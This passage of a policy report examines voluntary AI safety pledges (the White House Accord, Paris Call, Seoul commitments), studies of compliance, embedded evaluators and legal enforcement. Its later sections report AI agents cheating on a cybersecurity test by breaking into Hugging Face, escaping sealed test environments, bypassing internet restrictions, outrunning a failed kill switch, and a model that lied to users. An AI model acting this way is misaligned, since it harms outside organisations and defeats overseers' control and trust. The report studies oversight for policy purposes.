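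As Business Standard pointed out, the Accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. One company could hire an accounting firm to inspect its procedures while another hired hackers to attack its systems, and both would comply. Companies don't have to publish the results. The board committee must ensure that the company fixes any issues, but the company could do so after launching the model.

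The Accord also has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts noted in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Trump described it as "morally binding". Baker Botts also reported that some commentators had questioned how strict and clear the controls were. Both criticisms are fair, because the text doesn't define "robust" or specify how often auditors should return. A company could meet the requirement for an outside assessment with one short review.

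The signatories set deadlines on 3 December 2026, when they met members of the administration's task force. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House's statement. By 31 December, each company should hire an auditor, have an internal team and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day to review compliance.

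The promise to have an auditor by 1 January is firm, but companies only "aim" for their boards to meet by February, so a company that misses that date can say it tried. The dates are also in an awkward order, because an auditor could start work a month before the company has to have any minimum standards, and would have little to audit the controls against. The standards are internal, which suggests that each company will write its own, although the signatories also promised to develop shared ones.

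### Who oversees the Accord

No independent body does. The nearest equivalent is the Super Intelligence Force, a task force Trump announced on 4 October. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Clayton, its head, told CNBC that its first meeting had set out "a protocol and path" for implementing the Accord, as quoted in RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). The protocol does not appear to be public.

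According to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026), the Force has no statutory authority. It therefore can't fine a company for failing to hire an auditor, but it can put pressure on companies. Clayton said in an interview reported by MeriTalk that after Anthropic's agents submitted visa applications to the State Department, officials told the company to help the affected organisations and patch their systems. In October, the Force demanded that companies report incidents. This goes beyond the Accord, whose four layers include no duty to report anything to the government. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

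The Force has 120 days to make recommendations. Counted from 4 October, that period ends on 1 February 2027, one day after the target date for the board committees' meetings. The Force may therefore have to advise Trump on regulation with little evidence of whether the Accord works. In September Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, according to Hindustan Times, but he named no members. The Force may have taken the place of that proposed committee.

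### Firm and weak promises in the Paris Call

The Paris Call covers more subjects than the Accord, and its promises vary more in strength. In the firmest one, according to the text published by the Government of the Netherlands, developers promise "fail-safe mechanisms" that can halt the operations they control, even while a model is in training or only the company's staff are using it. The promise is not qualified by "where appropriate", so a signatory that had no way to stop a model in training would clearly be in breach.

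The developers promised to build the mechanisms but did not say what level of danger would make them shut a model down, so a company could have the mechanisms and never use them. The text also gives restrictions and pauses as examples, so a company may not need to be able to turn a system off completely. The phrase "within their control" excludes copies of open-weight models on other people's computers, which makes the promise less awkward for Meta than a general duty to stop its models would be.

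Developers promised much less on outside evaluation. They will support it "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", if the evaluators are "qualified" and the work is "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Each condition gives a reluctant company a way to refuse. If a government institute asked for four weeks with an unreleased model, the company could reply that the model isn't risky enough to justify that long, that the institute lacks the right expertise, or that testers have always had one week. The signatories did not appoint anyone to decide whether such a reply is reasonable.

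Without those conditions, the company would have to accept some independent evaluation of every model, though not necessarily four weeks of it. The reference to existing arrangements weakens the pledge most because it lets a company carry on as before. It may also have an innocent purpose, since companies already have agreements with CAISI and UK AISI and wouldn't want a public declaration to contradict the confidentiality terms. But the drafters could have protected those terms without mentioning existing "practices", a word that covers almost anything a company already does.

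A more general clause in the Call is much stricter. All signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have established or recognised, under those authorities' oversight and with independent third-party evaluation. This clause has no "where appropriate", but it requires nothing in countries without such standards. Even where standards exist, a company might argue that the conditions in the developers' clause apply. Lawyers often let a specific clause override a general one, which would support the company's argument, but the Call is a declaration and has no court to interpret it.

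The Call's text on incidents is weaker than the coverage of it suggests. President Macron wrote that participants had promised to get better at sharing warnings about serious incidents, according to Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic news report. Canada's BetaKit reported that the companies had committed to providing early warnings. The third part of the Call begins with a commitment to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems. But in the more detailed sentences after it, the signatories only "recognize the value" of stronger reporting and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". A company that kept quiet about a serious accident would go against the purpose of the Call, but critics would struggle to find a specific duty it had broken.

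The wording on other subjects is similarly soft. Developers "acknowledge" the danger that people will remove a model's safeguards, including through *abliteration*, a method of altering a model so that it stops refusing requests. Acknowledging the danger doesn't oblige them to reduce it. Developers are also "committed to working on" a governance structure with independent oversight, which they could do without ever completing one.

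Governments made a more useful promise about incidents when they committed to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, which employees can use to report accidents their company would prefer to hide. Unlike the Accord, the text also commits all signatories to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format, which would make results easier to compare. The text does not define "sensitive", however, so companies could probably withhold an embarrassing result by calling it a security matter.

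OpenAI and Anthropic signed both the Accord and the Paris Call. The Accord requires an outsider to check their controls, whatever the level of risk, and in the Paris Call they support outside evaluation of the models themselves, but only when they consider it appropriate. Even together, the texts don't guarantee that an outsider will test every new model before release. The 2023 promise of red-teaming with independent experts is still the better one to hold them to for such testing.

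### Shared risk limits and flexible wording

The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Paris Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, also pointed out that the Call sets no shared risk limits. A shared limit would be a level of danger at which every signatory has to stop, whatever its own policy. Without one, if two companies find the same danger in their models, one can withhold its model while the other releases, and both would comply with the Call. The cautious company might then lose customers to the other.

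Defenders of flexible wording can answer that nobody yet knows how to measure these dangers reliably. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-6 Astra attacked outside targets in 12% of runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, but in 0.4% when they ruled it out more explicitly. If the signatories had agreed to withhold any model that attacked in more than 5% of test runs, Astra would have passed or failed depending on the instructions. A usable limit would have to specify the instructions, the simulated environment and which safeguards were on, and new models could make the test obsolete within months. Companies might also train their models to pass that particular test.

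This is a good reason to leave a number out of a declaration that heads of government sign, but not to leave out everything else. The signatories could have promised to publish their own limits, name the tests they use, and announce within a fixed number of days when a model crosses a limit. They can do this with imperfect tests, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had already promised in Seoul to set thresholds. If measurement is immature, there is also more reason to let outsiders check a company's results, and the wording on evaluation makes such checks easier to refuse.

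The Paris Call offers little support for the idea that flexible wording might also attract companies that would reject a strict text, because Google and Meta stayed out anyway. China and the United States also stayed out, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions. A stricter text might have driven away OpenAI or Microsoft, but the available accounts don't show what either company would have accepted.

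The signatories left a way to agree on limits later by promising a common framework for evaluating models and managing their risks, supported by common technical standards. The Call cites the Seoul commitments as part of the groundwork, so the framework's drafters could start from thresholds companies have already published. But the Call sets no date for the framework and doesn't require it to include limits.

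### Who had signed, and when

The six companies that signed the Accord in September were the same six that met administration officials on 3 December, with Elon Musk's company now appearing as SpaceX instead of xAI.

The Paris lists are harder to reconcile. On 9 November, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries and noted that updates were still under way. The Dutch list, published a day later, had nine. Al Bayan's report may explain the difference, as it distinguishes the six countries that signed from the eight whose leaders joined Macron's meeting. Those eight and France are the nine countries on the Dutch list.

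The Dutch government may therefore have counted everyone at the meeting as a signatory, or Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom may have signed by the next day. Neither possibility explains why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list. On the evening of 10 November, Stanciuc was still reporting six countries and ten companies. The most important uncertainty is whether Britain signed, because UK AISI would be an obvious choice to carry out the evaluations the Call describes.

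The official texts also differ by one word. Signatories called for immediate results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add "verification" to this list, but the Canadian version does not. The word appears in the introduction, so it doesn't change what developers promise, but it is the only explicit reference there to checking whether anyone keeps those promises.

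None of these differences affects the five companies, and there is no known report of Google or Meta signing the Call since.

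## How far the pledges have been kept

The pledges rarely name anyone to check them, so academics, campaign groups and journalists have closely examined the White House commitments of 2023, the Bletchley statement and the Seoul commitments. The White House Accord and the Paris Call are too recent for a similar review. But there is already some evidence about a related promise that Anthropic and OpenAI made in September 2026, to let outside evaluators work inside their companies.

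### What counts as keeping a pledge

*Compliance* here means that a company's conduct meets a reasonable reading of its pledge. Compliance is hard to establish, partly because pledges use vague phrases like "work toward". Anyone who wants to hold a company to more than the bare minimum has to invent a standard the company never accepted.

Much of the relevant conduct is also private. Outsiders can see whether a company has published a safety framework, but not which employees can copy its unreleased model weights, and describing its defences in full would help thieves. Researchers therefore tend to measure what companies disclose, which can lead them to rank companies wrongly. Suppose two companies each make ten promises. Company A keeps nine but publishes evidence for only five, while Company B keeps six and publishes evidence for all six. A reviewer relying on public evidence would give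 A 50% and B 60%, although A kept more promises. A company could also publish a policy, ignore it, and still get credit for keeping its promise.

Even full compliance wouldn't prove that a pledge had changed anything. OpenAI and Anthropic were already red-teaming their models before July 2023, so they could keep part of their promise to the White House by continuing to do so.

### The White House commitments

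The most detailed check of the 2023 commitments is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the original text, and scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. The three indicators for red-teaming, for example, are whether the company tests its models internally, whether outside experts take part, and whether the tests cover all the risks that the text lists. A company got a point if its own publications contained enough evidence that it had met the indicator.

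The four authors collected documents up to the end of 2024, partly with an AI search tool, and ignored leaks and press reports. Two of them separately scored 480 combinations of company and indicator, with a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363 (75.6%), and all four settled the rest by discussion.

The table gives the results for the five companies, with the average for all 16.

| Commitment | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | All 16 |
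|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100% | 100% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 75% | 53% |
| Security of model weights | 67% | 67% | 33% | 67% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 100% | 100% | 50% | 100% | 50% | 34% |
| Watermarks and labels for AI content | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 71% | 100% | 86% | 71% | 71% | 64% |
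| Research on risks to society | 75% | 50% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 55% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 67% | 0% | 67% | 67% | 67% | 35% |
| All 30 indicators | 83% | 80% | 77% | 73% | 67% | 53% |

OpenAI met 25 of the 30 indicators, Anthropic 24, Google 23, Microsoft 22 and Meta 20. The order of the first four means little, because adjacent scores differ by only one indicator and the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions. The gap between these five companies and most of the others is more reliable. Apple came last with 13%.

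The totals also depend on how the text was divided into indicators. Seven of the 30 indicators cover public reporting and two cover rewards for reporting flaws, so a company raises its total more by writing about its models than by paying outsiders to find problems with them.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their abstract and 23% in their results, and either figure would be the lowest for any of the eight pledges. The figures differ because the paper lists Palantir, a data-analysis company, among those with no points but gives it full marks in the table. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness about security would undermine it, which is a fair reason for companies to withhold some information. They also point out that for each indicator in this category, at least one company had published evidence, so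 the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

The companies averaged 34% for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Secrecy doesn't explain that score, because such rewards only work if people know about them. The companies' 92% average for watermarks overstates how well they did, because half of them didn't make models that produce images or sound, and most of those got full marks for having nothing to label. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

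Companies earned some of their points through the research collaborations described earlier. All 16 met the indicator for joining a safety forum because they belonged to the NIST consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for sharing information with governments, through their 2024 agreements with the US institute. A research agreement can therefore help a company keep a pledge, even though the agreement itself contains no such promise. Consortium membership did not count as information sharing because the study found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information there. Google and Microsoft have since signed with CAISI and would probably meet the information-sharing indicator today.

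A company can score low because it didn't act on a commitment or because it didn't disclose what it did. Only one of the eight commitments included a promise to publish information, so companies could have kept the other seven in private. Microsoft, for instance, got no point for outside red-teaming, but the study can't establish whether outsiders had tested its models. The study attributes this uncertainty to the design of the commitments, since the White House set up no way to monitor them. It recommends that companies report within about six months what they have done to keep a new pledge and whether they would have done it anyway.

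### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they set a deadline. Each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, announced that 10 of the 16 original signatories had not publicly fulfilled the whole commitment. It gave six companies an F and Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

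However, all five companies had published a framework and appear in the March 2025 version of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. The Midas Project still put Meta among the ten, so it must have objected to the content of Meta's framework. Nvidia, which signed after the summit, was late, and xAI had only a draft in March. Both had published final versions by December.

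Four companies had joined the original 16 by then. METR listed six of the 20 as having no framework, including Mistral AI. It also noted that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. That makes eight without a framework for severe risks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the same number and points out that none of the three Chinese signatories had published one. So 40% of the signatories had still not kept the simplest promise in the text, to publish such a framework, ten months after the deadline.

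The published frameworks also contain less than the Seoul text called for. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 published frameworks for SaferAI, a research nonprofit. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and assign responsibility for them. Each criterion is weighted and scored from 0 to 100%, and a commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". One or two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed it for consistency.

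The median score among the 12 frameworks was 18%. A company that copied the best provision on each criterion from these frameworks would score 54%, so most companies could do much better by using provisions that already exist. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This is a serious weakness because the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model relies on the company having decided what is too dangerous. Many frameworks use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them.

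The scores are not a reliable measure of safety. Stelling and colleagues judged only the documents, so a company with strong private practices and a thin framework would do badly. They also gave credit for having a threshold without judging whether it was set at a sensible level. They took their benchmark from industries with decades of experience and call it aspirational.

The newest broad review is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. It assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts read the evidence and graded the companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones secret. SaferAI's scores are much easier to check because it published its reasoning for each one.

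| Company | Framework published by March 2025 | SaferAI score, 2025 | Index grade for frameworks, 2026 | Index grade overall, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | 33% | C+ | C |
| Anthropic | Yes | 34% | B- | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | Yes | 18% | Not graded | Not graded |
| Meta | Yes | 21% | C- | D+ |

The panel's most important finding was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some of the companies now make a pause depend on what their competitors do.

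Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic risks, and several of the panel's reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models' weights. These are reasons to be careful with the grades. But the finding about pauses doesn't depend on the panel's views, since anyone can compare the old and new versions of a framework. SaferAI, using a different method, had also found that some companies weakened their commitments over time without explaining why.

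### Early access for the British institute

In June 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI would give British researchers early access to new models (Morrison, *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week*). At Bletchley that November the companies agreed to work with governments on testing models before and after release.

Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* reported that, by April 2024, three of the four main developers had not given the British institute access to their latest models before release. The claim came from a Politico report that named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and relied partly on unnamed sources. Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic, which had just released Claude 3, told Politico that testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice. Nick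 Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to jumping through hoops in every country and said the company's main relationship was with the American institute.

Clegg's answer fits the Bletchley text better than Sunak's description does, because the text contains no promise that every institute would see every model. In 2024, AISI wrote only that the companies had "agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations". Anthropic and OpenAI are harder to defend, because Sunak had announced on their behalf that they would provide early access. However, the words were his, and "early" might mean before most customers have a model or before anyone does.

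Access improved later that year, and by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were giving UK AISI prototypes and models without safeguards. In September 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. *AI Round-Up* (2026), by the London law firm Fladgate, called this a first for a major model, but Claude 3 was an earlier case if Politico was right. Over three years the companies have kept the promise late and with interruptions, and its wording was loose enough for them to deny breaking it.

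### OpenAI's 20% of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over the next four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20%.

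OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, which was less than many people assumed. If it had secured 100 units by then, it promised 20 in total, or an average of five a year until July 2027, even if its supply had meanwhile grown to 1,000. On a strict reading, OpenAI hasn't broken the promise yet, because it could still use the rest before the deadline and count alignment research by other teams toward the total.

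Altman responded to Leike's criticism by saying that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it. This was a statement of intentions, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published figures showing whether it kept the pledge. It could publish the share of the original 20% that it has used without revealing much. Dissolving the team within a year made it less likely that anyone inside the company would insist on the full amount.

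### Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published a model card, a short document on a model's abilities and limitations, about three weeks later. The first version of the card had little detail on dangerous capabilities. In 2023 Google had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new models it released, including the results of its safety evaluations. At the Seoul summit it had also promised to be open about how it assessed risks.

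Google called the March release experimental and planned to publish full documentation once the model was generally available. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers, including UK AISI, had examined the model.

Neither pledge explicitly requires the documents to appear on the day of release, so Google has an argument based on the wording. That argument is weak given the pledges' purpose, because the public could already use the model in March and the "experimental" label didn't make it less capable. If companies can postpone a safety report by choosing a label, the report arrives after the people it should inform have made their decisions. This is still the mildest of the disputed cases, because Google did publish within weeks.

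### Anthropic's promise to pause

The first version of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause if a model's capabilities got ahead of its safeguards. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

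Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful developers continued, the world could end up less safe, which is the reasoning of the assurance game. The argument may well be correct, but Anthropic already had rivals when it made its original promise in 2023. That promise was valuable because it applied even when a pause would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew it as competition made a pause more damaging.

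Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework is also hard to reconcile with its Seoul pledge to hold back any model that exceeds the company's own thresholds, which has no exception for a close race. Anthropic published its reasons for the revision, as the Seoul text requires, but revising the framework doesn't remove the pledge. Anthropic would break the pledge if it followed version 3.0 and continued with a model above its own limit because a rival was close behind, but nobody has shown that it has done so.

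Anthropic's policy has kept changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists two further versions in April 2026, one in May, and then a version 3.4. To check a particular release against the policy, a reader first has to work out which version applied that day. Anthropic at least keeps its revisions public, and the Index panel still gave it the best grade for frameworks. SaferAI's 34% is for version 2.2, which came before the change.

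### Restraint without a clear promise

Companies slowed down or stopped several times in the summer and autumn of 2026 because of a series of accidents, though no public pledge clearly required them to. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic's models had entered outside organisations' real systems from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes both cases.

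On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026) says it held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

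OpenAI went further after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions on 20 September. The company paused all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Fladgate reports that on the same day an automatic kill switch failed and a model ran for more than two hours before engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards. It must have resumed some of this work later in the year, because UK AISI was then testing GPT-6.2 Astra on a simulated network.

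On 28 September OpenAI also confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been good at lying to users in internal tests. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" and that OpenAI had to balance persistence at a task against unauthorised behaviour. Fladgate called the decision a rare case of a developer halting a release over safety.

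OpenAI's own framework gives some support for the August pause. It requires safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level, and on 7 August OpenAI had announced that it could not rule out that level of cyber risk for Astra. A company that takes its framework seriously would restrict its work until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI did not name Astra as Critical until 1 September, so in August it was acting on a suspicion, which is more cautious than waiting for proof.

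The framework explains the GPT-6.1 decision less well, because these frameworks are mainly about catastrophic harms, which are very different from lying to users. SaferAI did note that OpenAI's framework covers risks such as models that undermine their safeguards, and a dishonest model might be more likely to do that. But the decision seems to have come from a broader internal standard that OpenAI hasn't published in full. It can't have come from the White House Accord, which the companies signed a day later.

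Oddly, Anthropic paused some of its work six months after it gave up its promise to pause. This pause was narrower than the promised one, covering particular tests and training environments rather than the development of whole models. Anthropic could go several weeks without its riskier environments much more easily than several months without a new model. Still, it showed more caution than a reader of version 3.0 would have expected.

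In July the Index had described every company's support for a pause as heavily conditional, because each would stop only if well-funded rivals in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time. OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some work without such a deal. But these pauses lasted only weeks, and the companies had reasons besides concern for the public. Breaking into other organisations' systems exposes a company to lawsuits and investigations, and customers don't want a product that lies to them. The pauses show that a company can slow down without a pledge, but not that it would do so if slowing down were expensive and nobody outside had heard about the problem.

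### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with employee-level access, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI, but neither set a deadline.

One reason to have evaluators work inside an AI company is that tests of a finished model have limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is hard to learn much from a test beyond the particular setting (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026). Evaluators inside the company can read training records and ask the staff what went wrong.

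Anthropic has largely kept its promise with one evaluator, METR. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems by 15 October. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what was removed.

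Other evaluators get much less access than METR, which is in the highest of Anthropic's three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest. It is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Arguably, only the top tier matches what Amodei promised. Reuters also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic became more open during the negotiations.

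Anthropic's first named evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, was less independent than METR. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and Anthropic pays for it directly. The two companies already had a joint business group. Tom's Guide noted that a group of evaluators had argued in an open letter against this kind of significant commercial relationship between an embedded evaluator and the laboratory it assesses. Anthropic concedes that nobody has yet settled the standards for access, reporting and funding.

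OpenAI took longer. In October it fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with evaluators. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the three shared. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak to third parties, which would make it harder for evaluators to rely on staff interviews.

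On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI looking for evidence that training has rewarded models for working against their developers, and for signs that models have tried to do so during internal use. Apollo plans two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

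A more restrictive condition bars Apollo from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning, but no document proves it and OpenAI won't confirm it. Apollo could report that OpenAI had declined to confirm something relevant, but not what the engineer said.

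The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. His argument is stronger than OpenAI's, because OpenAI gives each evaluator what it needs for a particular assessment, while an evaluator with employee-level access could follow a problem into areas that nobody had planned to examine. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, which are weaker than Altman's pledge. OpenAI also calls the agreements a first phase, so it may still extend the access.

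By late November, Anthropic had kept the central part of the promise with one nonprofit, and OpenAI had kept a weaker version with four. Both acted within about two months, though no law required it. The value of the access will depend on whether the evaluators publish something the companies would have preferred to keep private.

### Which promises companies kept

Companies have most often kept promises that require few resources and leave public evidence. All five published a safety framework. All 16 companies in the White House study joined a forum and reported on their models' capabilities, which also advertises the models. They did worse on promises that require more resources or that outsiders can't observe, such as protecting model weights. Their record on giving testers access falls in between, with deep cooperation in some years and gaps in others.

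Companies have the poorest record on promises to withhold models. No company has clearly released a model that its own published framework required it to withhold, but that is partly because four companies loosened the promise first. Compliance rates leave out commitments that were rewritten before they applied, so they make the pledges look more effective than they are. Anyone who tracks the pledges should count withdrawals as well as violations.

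This pattern fits the earlier point that a company keeps a promise when breaking it would hurt the company more than keeping it. Publishing a framework takes a few months of staff time, and not having one is embarrassing. Delaying a flagship model could cost a great deal, and until recently few outsiders would have known that a delay was called for. But other explanations fit too. In the White House study, the six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. The members may have learned from one another, or companies that cared more about safety may have been more likely to join. Most are also large companies with plenty of staff to write reports, and all six were in the first group to sign the commitments, in July 2023.

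Timing is the best evidence that a pledge changed what companies did. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks in early February 2025, within days of the Seoul deadline. All three are unlikely to have finished in the same fortnight without the deadline. Anthropic had published its policy eight months before the Seoul summit, so the pledge can't explain that policy. The deadline had no visible effect on the eight signatories that still lacked a framework at the end of 2025.

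The deadline seems to have led companies to produce documents where they were already willing and had the staff. There is no comparable evidence that any pledge caused a delay. The clearest delays on record, in August and September 2026, followed accidents that the companies could no longer keep private.

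## When a voluntary promise gains legal force

The accidents of 2026 also brought safety promises into court. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, claiming among other things that its safety promises were deceptive. No law had required OpenAI to make those promises, but California wants a judge to attach legal consequences to them.

A company's promise is *enforceable* if an outsider can get a court or regulator to order the company to keep it or pay for breaking it. Courts rarely enforce a public pledge directly, because the company usually got nothing in return for it and made it to nobody in particular. But a pledge can gain legal force through laws against misleading people, a contract that repeats it, or a statute that requires a company to follow its own policy.

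The table lists the main routes. A dagger marks a row not yet confirmed against the text of the law.

| Route | Why the promise matters | Who can enforce | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer protection | It misled customers | Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general | Orders, sometimes penalties |
| Securities law† | It misled investors | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investors | Penalties, damages |
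| Contracts and public procurement† | A contract includes it | The other party | Damages, loss of the contract |
| Negligence† | It helps to show what care was reasonable | People who suffered harm | Damages |
| California's SB 53 | The company must follow its own framework | State attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027† | As in California | State attorney general | Up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
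| Illinois's SB 315† | An outsider audits the company | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice† | Following the Code helps to show compliance with the Act | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

### Misleading customers and investors

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. A statement is deceptive if it would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. The agency usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it first obtains an order, then seeks penalties if the company violates that order. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook, now Meta, of breaking privacy promises it had voluntarily made to its users, and in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order.

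On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that the agency had not said whether it had found any violation.

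Many safety pledges would be hard to enforce this way. A company can argue that nobody chose its chatbot because of a promise to heads of government in Seoul. A promise also isn't deceptive if the company meant it at the time and later changed its mind, which makes it harder to prove deceptive than a false claim about the present.

California's case relies partly on such claims. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. He is suing under the state's Unfair Competition Law and calls the company's conduct a public nuisance. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI,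 Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That answers the charge of carelessness better than the charge of deception, since a company can mislead the public about a problem its rivals share. OpenAI also pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The court will have to decide what OpenAI promised and whether it kept those promises.

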